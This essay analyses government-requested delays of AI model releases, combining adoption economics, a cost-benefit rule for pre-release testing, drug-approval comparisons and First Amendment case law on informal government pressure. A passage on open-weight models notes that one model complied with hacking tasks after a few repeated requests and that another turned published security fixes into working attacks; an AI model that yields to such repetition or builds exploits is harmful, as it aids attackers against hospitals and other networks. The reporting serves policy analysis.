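In their worked example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will happen, and if it does, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the industries that have adopted the technology then cannot stop using it, and the annual damage in each is one to five times its output. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly, starting with the industries where the damage would be smallest. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

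Although it seems odd, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses little by comparison.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns as time passes without a disaster, however few people use the technology. If μ is the current chance that a disaster lies ahead and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ). With their numbers, 20 years without a disaster would lower μ from 20% to about 8%, but 30 days would lower it only to 19.93%. Their result therefore gives almost no support to a 30-day hold spent only waiting. For so short a hold to be useful, officials would have to run tests that reveal far more in a month than waiting does.

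They also warn that their conclusions depend on these assumptions, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. They consider a policy that would let low-risk industries adopt freely while high-risk ones wait. For a general-purpose model, the nearest equivalent is probably to filter hacking requests and leave the rest of the model available to everyone.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. His main model has two periods, and the government discovers harm only if people use the AI in the first. The more they use it, the more likely the government is to discover any harm.

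Suppose a model brings a benefit of 1 in each period, has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and does 4 of harm in each period if it is. The government values the second period at 90% of the first. Releasing the model to everyone loses 0.2 on average in the first period, because the expected harm is 1.2. By the end of that period, the government knows whether the model is dangerous. It withdraws a dangerous model and keeps a safe one, so the second period adds an expected 0.63 (70% of 0.9). The total expected gain is 0.43, so the government should release the model despite the expected loss in the first period, purely because of what it will learn.

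That conclusion holds only if the government can withdraw the model. Gans also works out what happens if it cannot, and what happens if laboratory tests reveal the harm without anyone using the model. The table compares each case with one in which the government expects to learn nothing.

| How the government learns | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| From people using the AI | Faster first-period adoption | Slower if the AI looks beneficial on balance. Faster or unchanged if it looks harmful |
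| From laboratory tests | No change | Slower if the AI looks beneficial on balance. No change if it looks harmful |

The surprising entry is that adoption is faster for an AI that looks harmful and that nobody can withdraw. A government with those beliefs would otherwise allow no use at all, and it can be worth accepting a small amount of permanent harm to find out whether those beliefs are wrong.

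Both kinds of learning matter for the flaw-finding model, because a laboratory test can measure its abilities but not how criminals and hospitals would respond to it. Gans thinks testing in advance works best where the laboratory resembles the outside world, as with drugs and buildings, and less well where the outcome depends on how people respond.

### A rule for one release

A simple rule can combine these considerations. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, H the harm it does if it is dangerous, and p the chance that it is dangerous. Let d be the chance that a test catches a dangerous model, f the chance that the test blocks a safe one, and c the loss from waiting for the test.

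If the model is dangerous and the test catches it, the government avoids the harm but also gives up the benefit, so it gains H − B. This happens with probability pd. If the model is safe and the test blocks it, the public loses B, which happens with probability (1 − p)f. The cost of waiting, c, falls due whatever the test finds. Delay therefore pays when

pd(H − B) > (1 − p)fB + c

Suppose, using invented figures, that H is $500 billion, B is $20 billion and c is $1 billion. Suppose also that 1% of such models are dangerous, and that the test catches half of those and blocks 5% of safe ones. The left side is 0.01 × 0.5 × $480 billion, or $2.4 billion. The right side is 0.99 × 0.05 × $20 billion plus $1 billion, or $1.99 billion, so delay is better by $0.41 billion.

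Now suppose the developer can withdraw the model, and would do so after it had caused $50 billion of harm and $1 billion of benefit. Catching the model in advance then saves only $49 billion. The left side falls to $0.245 billion, so delay costs about eight times what it is worth.

| What happens after a mistake | Left side | Right side | Does delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model | $2.4 billion | $1.99 billion | Narrowly |
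| The developer withdraws it after $50 billion of harm | $0.245 billion | $1.99 billion | No |
| The developer withdraws it after $450 billion of harm | $2.245 billion | $1.99 billion | Narrowly |
| Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model, but officials free a wrongly blocked one after three more months | $2.4 billion | $1.15 billion | Yes |

The third row shows that hosted models are not always safe to try. If the harm arrives all at once, or if attackers hide it well, the developer may shut the model down too late to help. The last row assumes that three extra months cost $3 billion, in line with $1 billion for the first. Delay is a much better policy when officials admit their mistakes quickly.

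Small changes can reverse the narrow result in the first row, which holds only if the test catches at least 41% of dangerous models. If a 90-day review cost $3 billion, as the 90 days in the draft order of May might have, it would have to catch at least 83%. A longer review might well catch more, but probably not twice as many.

The chance of danger, p, is the hardest number to know. Delay is worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.8% if the model can't be withdrawn. If the developer can withdraw it after $50 billion of harm, p has to exceed about 7.8%. I can't see how a month of testing could distinguish 0.5% from 1%, but it might distinguish either from 8%.

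The Supreme Court has used a similar calculation. In the Nebraska case, Burger borrowed the appeals judge Learned Hand's version of p multiplied by H and asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction. Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case is far stricter. It requires damage that will "surely" follow, so a 1% chance of disaster wouldn't meet it, however large the disaster.

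The rule can include a presumption against prior restraints by requiring a wide margin. Suppose a court required the left side to be at least five times the right. Officials would then have to show a danger of about 4% instead of 0.8%, even for a model that nobody could withdraw. One reason for this margin is that the officials who want the delay also supply the estimates.

Officials might also abuse the power to block releases. If they blocked one safe model in 50 out of favouritism, on top of their honest mistakes, the expected cost of each review would rise by about $0.4 billion, which would cancel nearly all of the gain in the first row.

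### Hosted and open-weight releases

By this reasoning, a government should worry most about open-weight releases. But the 2026 framework reportedly covers only closed models, so the government has been delaying the models that developers can most easily withdraw.

The strongest models are closed, so a new and dangerous ability will probably appear in one of them first. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, and an American agency cannot delay those. But it could ask an American company to wait before publishing weights, which is the step nobody can reverse.

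Releasing a hosted version first would also give officials some of the evidence Gans has in mind. If thousands of people use a model on its developer's servers for three months, the developer learns how they try to misuse it while it can still switch the model off, and can then decide whether to release the weights. The evidence would be incomplete, because the hosted version has filters and monitoring that a downloaded copy lacks, and some attackers would avoid a service that keeps records.

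### Rivals a few months behind

Blocking a model achieves less if people can soon download another one like it. Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first public closed model to reach an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be longer.

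Other general estimates are close to this. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months for models since January 2026. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports an estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in hacking ability, which is what matters for the flaw-finding model. In October, Barry compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with closed models for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months for two earlier open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The American testers at CAISI also judged one of those models, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

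A lead in general ability can disappear quickly. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, less than five months after Fable 5 launched, and by Raschka's figures Kimi scores higher than Fable 5 did. Anyone with enough hardware can now run a model with more general ability than Fable 5, which the government took off the market in June, though that model is probably not better at hacking.

The rule changes when a rival model will soon be released. Suppose the flaw-finding model's harm would build up evenly over two years, and an open-weight model with the same abilities will arrive in six months. Blocking the first model then prevents only a quarter of the harm, so the left side falls from $2.4 billion to $0.6 billion. Users denied a safe model would also get most of its benefits from the rival, which cuts the right side to about $1.25 billion. The right side is still larger, so delay is still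 not worthwhile.

But AISI calls those six months preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. If defenders fix most of those weaknesses, the delay prevents harm long after the rival arrives. A 30-day review uses only about a sixth or a seventh of a six-to-seven-month lead, so defenders would still get the closed model well before attackers got its open-weight equivalent.

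Fixes also have to reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turned them into working attacks. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A hospital gains little from a month of early access if it installs the resulting fixes three months later.

Attackers face few other obstacles. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the open-weight models it tested in July, occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after being asked a few more times. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks from the nonprofit SaferAI. The largest open-weight models do need expensive hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3, an earlier version of the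 current leader, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. That would stop a lone criminal with a laptop but not a government, and smaller open-weight models need much less hardware.

Restrictions on closed models also push defenders towards open ones. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, explains why Hacktron, a firm that tests the security of its customers' software, began trying open-weight models in its own tools. The firm feared losing a closed model to export controls and, even more, that a developer would quietly add safeguards that made the model worse at security work. The paper describes a test in which eight models each looked for 15 flaws that the makers of a small web application had already fixed, and concludes that open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones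 by a narrow margin. Hacktron sells security tools, so the paper is weak evidence about the size of the gap. It is better evidence that a defender who expects interruptions will pay for a substitute, and this cost continues after the government lifts a restriction.

### What faster drug approval did

Nobody has measured how many lives or dollars are lost when an AI model's release is delayed. Economists have tried to measure this for medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve before a company can sell them.

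Sam Peltzman (1973) studied a 1962 law that required companies to prove a new drug was effective as well as safe. The law also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale if the regulator had not objected by a deadline. Peltzman used the pattern of earlier years to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. Fewer than half that many did. He found little sign that the law had kept many useless drugs off the market, and estimated that consumers lost about as much as they would from a 5% to 10% tax on medicines. His method attributes the whole shortfall to the law, so if researchers had also been running out of easy discoveries, he overestimated its effect.

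Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, studied a change that sped up drug reviews instead. From 1992, companies paid the FDA fees, and in return it had to meet review deadlines. Using data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals, they estimated that faster access to medicines added 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs took away at most about 56,000. They reached this extreme upper limit by assuming that the deadlines were responsible for every drug later withdrawn on safety grounds, and that none of those drugs had helped anyone.

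On those figures, faster approval did far more good than harm. But the upper limit is only as reliable as the count of deaths behind it, which came from voluntary reports from patients, doctors and companies, and such reports miss most cases. One of the withdrawn drugs was the painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004. David Graham and colleagues (2005) compared patients' medical records and estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious cases of heart disease in the United States.

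If 44% of the lower number died, and each lost the 16.2 years that Philipson and colleagues assumed, Vioxx alone caused the loss of about 627,000 years of life. That is twice their highest estimate of the years gained from faster review. A slower review might have approved Vioxx too, so this doesn't prove that the deadlines were a mistake. But one rare error can outweigh years of good decisions, which is why H matters so much in the rule.

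Vioxx also shows that a recall can come too late to prevent permanent harm. Merck took the drug off the market only after five years, because the heart attacks it caused looked like any others. Break-ins that used a particular AI model could be just as hard to tell apart from other break-ins.

Drugs are an imperfect comparison, and the differences don't all support the same policy. Drug reviews take many months and a frontier model's review takes 30 days, so waiting does less harm per product for AI. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, whereas developers keep changing their models and attackers keep finding new ways to use them, so test results go out of date sooner. Patients who take a drug also accept its risks in the hope of getting better, while a model can harm people who never used it, for example when an attacker uses it to take down a hospital's network.

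## Voluntary staged release and government pressure

OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 in June at the White House's request, though no law required it to. If a developer could have refused a delay, the delay is not a prior restraint, however long it lasts. But courts don't assume a delay was voluntary just because it is described that way, since officials can often get what they want without issuing an order.

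Suppose the developer of the imagined flaw-finding model gives it to 50 hospitals and banks in March and to everyone else in May. The public waits two months whatever the reason, but the legal position depends on why the developer waited.

| Why the developer waits | Example | First Amendment position |
|---|---|---|
| It decides to by itself | OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and the first release of Mythos Preview | No issue, because no official is involved |
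| It joins a government programme | The testing agreements of 2024 | Usually no issue, if it can leave without a penalty |
| An official asks it to | A request that it could safely refuse | No issue |
| An official threatens it | The booksellers in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* | Much the same as an order to wait |

SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* describes the 2024 agreements, which let the unit now called CAISI test new models before and after release and suggest improvements. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes that developers take part because they find it useful. The measures of 2026 are harder to classify as voluntary because people disagree about whether the developers could have refused.

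### Staging a release by choice

The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. Users therefore have no constitutional complaint when a developer decides by itself to make them wait.

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English. The company feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February 2019 it published only the smallest version, about a twelfth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI could have stopped at any stage, but because it published the weights each time, it could not take back the versions it had already released.

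In the meantime OpenAI worked with outside researchers. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In November OpenAI said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it offered GPT-2 as a test case for developers of more powerful models.

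The lack of observed misuse doesn't show whether the caution was necessary. It might mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that the people misusing it were hard to spot. The delay also could not have lasted much longer. In August, two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

A staged release also lets a private company decide who gets protection first. A hospital that isn't on the developer's list has nobody to appeal to, and criminals with other tools can attack it during the two months that listed hospitals have to patch their networks. Developers have commercial reasons to start with large firms, which pay more and are easier to vet. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the government's "trusted partners" scheme could create a tier of companies with preferential access to the best models. A developer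 could create the same tier by choosing its partners without government help. Competition law, or a duty to publish the selection criteria, would deal with this better than the First Amendment.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a staged release was the developer's own decision. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first give only trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. That is reason enough for the limit, but as long as the review framework is secret, the public can't know whether officials also asked for it.

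### How courts recognise a threat

The presumption against prior restraints got its modern wording in a case about official letters to a book distributor. In 1956 Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which told distributors which titles it considered unsuitable for people under 18. Max Silverstein, the wholesaler for Bantam's paperbacks in most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. In them the commission thanked him in advance for his cooperation, reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions, and told him that the police had the list too. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done in response. Silverstein withdrew the books from shops, including books that adults could lawfully buy.

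Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, since it could not ban a book or fine anyone. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the state 8–1. Justice Brennan wrote that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them, and that Silverstein's compliance was therefore not voluntary. The commission's informality made things worse, because a licensing board would at least have had to give a decision that someone could appeal. Brennan did not rule out private discussions between officials and a distributor about what the law requires.

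A company under government pressure may deny that it was pressured. In June 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and MasterCard asking them to stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified-advertising website whose adult section he blamed for sex trafficking. His letter referred to the money-laundering laws, and both companies cut Backpage off within days. Visa later said that it had not felt threatened, but Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit gave this little weight because a company has obvious reasons not to admit giving in to a sheriff. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015) he ordered Dart to stop, although Dart probably could not have carried out his threat. The ruling did not vindicate Backpage, which federal agents seized in 2018.

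*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) gave courts a more systematic test. Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that, after a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its unrelated breaches if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She also sent guidance letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the NRA. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation.

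The justices looked at the official's words and tone, her power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. No single factor is decisive. The Lloyd's meeting suggests that an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat of punishment, which matters for AI companies that need many things from the government. But after the case returned to the appeals court, that court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was personally immune from damages.

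A month after *Vullo*, the Court made such cases harder to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Court dismissed the claims 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The users needed to show that a particular official's pressure had led a particular platform to restrict their own posts, but the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had started doing so before the officials contacted them. To stop future pressure, the users also had to show that it would probably happen again.

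These cases do not fully cover AI, because *Vullo* forbids officials to use threats to suppress views they dislike, and the officials of 2026 were worried about hacking. If a court found that they had coerced a developer, it would probably treat the request as an order and then ask whether the government could lawfully have given it. If releasing a model is speech at all, the court would most likely apply intermediate scrutiny to a delay based on the model's hacking ability.

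### Mythos, GPT-5.6 and the framework

The factors from *Vullo* point in different directions for each of the measures.

| | Wider access to Mythos | GPT-5.6 preview | 30-day framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | Officials opposed the plan, but their exact words aren't public | Two White House offices asked for a limited release | The executive order calls it voluntary |
| Power over the developer | Doubtful legal authority, but agencies were customers and were fighting Anthropic in court | The Commerce Department had just used export controls against a rival | The same export powers remain available |
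| How the developer took it | Anthropic complied and spoke of collaborative talks | OpenAI agreed, but told staff this was not its preferred long-term approach | Companies shown the framework agreed to it |
| Mention of consequences | None reported | None reported | None known |

There is decent evidence that the developers were cooperating, and companies that fear their own models have good reasons to want the government's help. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic switched Fable 5 off, and that the White House had already seen what the model could do. The source denied that the administration was suddenly intervening more forcefully. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it.

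Others think OpenAI no longer had a real choice by the time it decided. Semafor calls the reviews "nominally voluntary". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, goes further and describes the June order as, in practice, a compulsory licensing system whose requirements even the administration doesn't seem to know. Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, argues that the order's promise not to require permission means little if officials can restrict any model they haven't cleared as soon as it launches.

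Accounts conflict about what happened before the Commerce Department's letter, and the lesson for OpenAI depends on which is right. One official said that Anthropic had refused to pause Fable's release. Brown cites an Axios report that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected. A company can lose its product for refusing a request if the official is right, or even after giving notice and hearing no objection if Axios is right. Either way, the next developer would be wise to wait for explicit approval.

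A request can become compulsory in practice without a threat. Suppose waiting a month would cost the developer of the flaw-finding model $20 million in sales, while a shutdown after launch would cost it $200 million because customers who had built products on the model would leave. The developer would then do better to wait if it thought refusing carried more than a 10% chance of a shutdown. The letter of 12 June must have raised most developers' estimate of that chance.

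I would put the GPT-5.6 preview between a request and a threat. The Commerce Secretary, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, discussed the model with Sam Altman on 24 June, when Fable had been off for 12 days. His involvement is strong evidence of the government's power, and OpenAI's reluctance also points towards a threat, but a court would want to know what the officials said. The refusal over Mythos came before the letter and looks more like a request, though from a government that had recently punished Anthropic. Chilson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought it did little harm at the time but set a worrying precedent, because informal decisions favour well-connected firms.

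The framework could also become harder to refuse over time. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary schemes to become a standard of care once most of an industry joins them. If a developer skipped the review and criminals then used its model against a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would ask why the developer hadn't done what its rivals did. The risk of liability afterwards could therefore push developers to accept a delay that the government says is optional.

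Joining is also easier for some developers than others. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the August preview. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework's text.

### Punishing a company that says no

A developer that refuses may need protection from the government's response. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, tested how much protection the First Amendment offers.

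Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the models. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

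In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on its First Amendment claim. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have.

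Officials had supplied much of the evidence themselves. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and the department wrote in its four-page justification that the risk had grown partly because the company was increasingly hostile in the press. Lin also found the officials' conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. They had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before declaring it a danger, and afterwards told Amodei the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

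The government argued that the dispute was about contract terms and involved no speech. Lin cited *Vullo*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about business relationships. She also thought the punishment was made public to deter others, presumably including other AI companies. This somewhat supports the view that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind in June, though Lin was not asked about GPT-5.6.

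The ruling protects a developer that criticises the government better than one that only refuses a request, which gives developers a legal reason to make their refusals public. Lin relied on Anthropic's public statements and found that its negotiating position alone would not have led to the penalties. If a developer quietly released a model on day 10 of a 30-day review and then lost its export permission, it would have to show either that officials were punishing it for something it had said or that the release was itself speech.

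Brown suspects that the Commerce Department's letter was further retaliation against Anthropic, and notes that Hegseth posted the next day that expelling the company had been the right move. David Sacks denied any connection. Under Lin's test, the government would have a much stronger defense than it had in February, because Amazon's report gave it a reason for the letter unrelated to anything Anthropic had said. It would still need to prove that it would have sent the same letter to a company it liked.

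Lin found a separate violation of the Fifth Amendment, which requires fair procedure before the government takes away certain rights. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government labeled it an adversary and shut it out of federal work. A hearing could have corrected officials' mistaken belief that the company could disable models already running on military systems. This kind of claim does not depend on whether an AI model is speech. But the June letter attached no comparable label, so Anthropic would have had to identify another protected right that it had lost.

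The Pentagon can still buy its AI elsewhere, and higher courts may disagree with Lin. The government's appeal of her earlier, temporary order is on hold until an appeals court in Washington, D.C. decides a related case. She issued that order 17 days after Anthropic sued, about as long as the controls on Fable lasted.

### Cryptography research and the AI accord

By late 2026 the government was making requests about research as well as releases. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says the National Security Agency wanted the companies to do such work only through small teams that coordinate with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that officials feared China might steal the results.

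It is unclear how far the companies complied. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused the research at the agency's request. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that announced no pause. The two companies said they had restricted access to the findings, were consulting the government closely on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods. They also endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that testing continues. The reports of a pause and of continued testing could both be true if the companies stopped looking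 for new attacks but still check what each model can do before releasing it.

A researcher who wants to publish a mathematical result has a stronger free-speech claim than a developer who wants to release weights. The NSA has relied on voluntary restraint by cryptographers before. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that they voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The rules now under discussion would go further. According to The Block, they could require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements. If they did, and researchers needed permission to publish, the rules would amount to licensing scientific papers.

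There is still a good case for a short, voluntary silence here, because nobody can take back a published attack and each month of delay gives banks and hospitals time to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to safer cryptography in the first half of 2027. But people who aren't told of the danger can't prepare for it. The Block quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complaining of having to make decisions based on "whisper networks".

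VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models or explain what power officials used, so it is unclear whether the developers agreed. If officials did reject models, the executive order's statement that it creates no permit requirement describes only part of what the government does.

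The administration's AI accord is more clearly voluntary. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a four-point plan for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding," but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

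The companies set dates when they met the government's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and, CNA (2026) reports, will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

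None of these promises requires anyone's approval for a release, so the accord is not a prior restraint, even if the companies felt pressured to sign it. It also does little to deter carelessness, because a company that misses a date faces no stated penalty. That could change if officials began treating an unfinished audit as a reason to object to a model.

### The bird-flu papers

Scientists faced a similar request in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half the people known to have caught it. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

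In December an American panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the methods and the mutations. The board could only advise, but the US government had paid for both projects, so the scientists had reasons to listen. The journals held the papers, and in January flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work that ended up lasting a year.

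The plan was for scientists and health officials with a real need to receive the full details privately. Nobody found a workable way to choose them, and selecting trusted partners for an AI model presents the same difficulty. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. The board changed its mind after reviewing revised versions in late March, unanimously about Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 about Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had made clear that ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, after the Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence.

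The delay was useful because the board learned from it. The delay also stayed open to argument, since the board's recommendation was public, the journals' editors could dispute it, and it was known that six members still objected at the end. The American government has not shown that its reviews of models in 2026 led to similar learning or were open to similar argument. However, the board had months to decide about two papers, and a new model's rivals may catch up in less time than that.

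### When the developer does not object

The developer usually has the strongest claim against an unlawful delay, but it often has little interest in suing because it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. If it freely agreed to the delay, it has no grounds for complaint. When the developer doesn't sue, a legal challenge depends on whether anyone else can.

In *Bantam Books*, Silverstein did not sue, but four publishers did. Brennan explained that a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court, while a publisher loses its investment in the book. If publishers could not sue, much censorship would go unchallenged. Backpage similarly sued over a letter the sheriff sent to someone else.

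An AI developer, however, is both the publisher and the company under pressure. The nearest equivalent to Bantam is probably a customer that has built a product on the model, such as Legion, whose lawsuit over the June letter ended without a ruling. A hospital waiting for a model that has never been on sale is in a weaker position. In *Murthy*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that people who want to hear others' speech can sue only if they have a concrete connection to a particular speaker. A hospital with a signed contract for early access might qualify, but one that only hoped to buy the model later probably would not.

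The hospital would also have to prove that officials caused its wait. For GPT-5.6, it could cite Altman's public statement that OpenAI had planned an open launch, which is stronger evidence than the users in *Murthy* had. If a developer had already planned a staged release, the hospital would find it very hard to show that the government added to the wait. It would also have to sue the officials rather than OpenAI, because the First Amendment does not bind OpenAI.

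The GPT-5.6 preview ended after 12 days, so a judge could at most forbid future requests, and only if the hospital showed that another was likely to affect it. The government's emails to developers about trusted partners continued until at least 17 September, which suggests the practice did not end with one model. But users can't challenge requests they don't know about. Protect Democracy can sue for the records because the Freedom of Information Act, unlike the First Amendment, doesn't require a requester to show that the government harmed it.

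Brown mentions the JAWBONE Act, a bill from Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz meant to curb indirect government censorship on social media, television and AI systems. For staged releases, the most useful rule might be that officials who ask a developer to wait must put the request and their reasons in writing, and publish both once the model is out. A developer that was glad to cooperate would lose little, and its customers could see whether it had been free to refuse.
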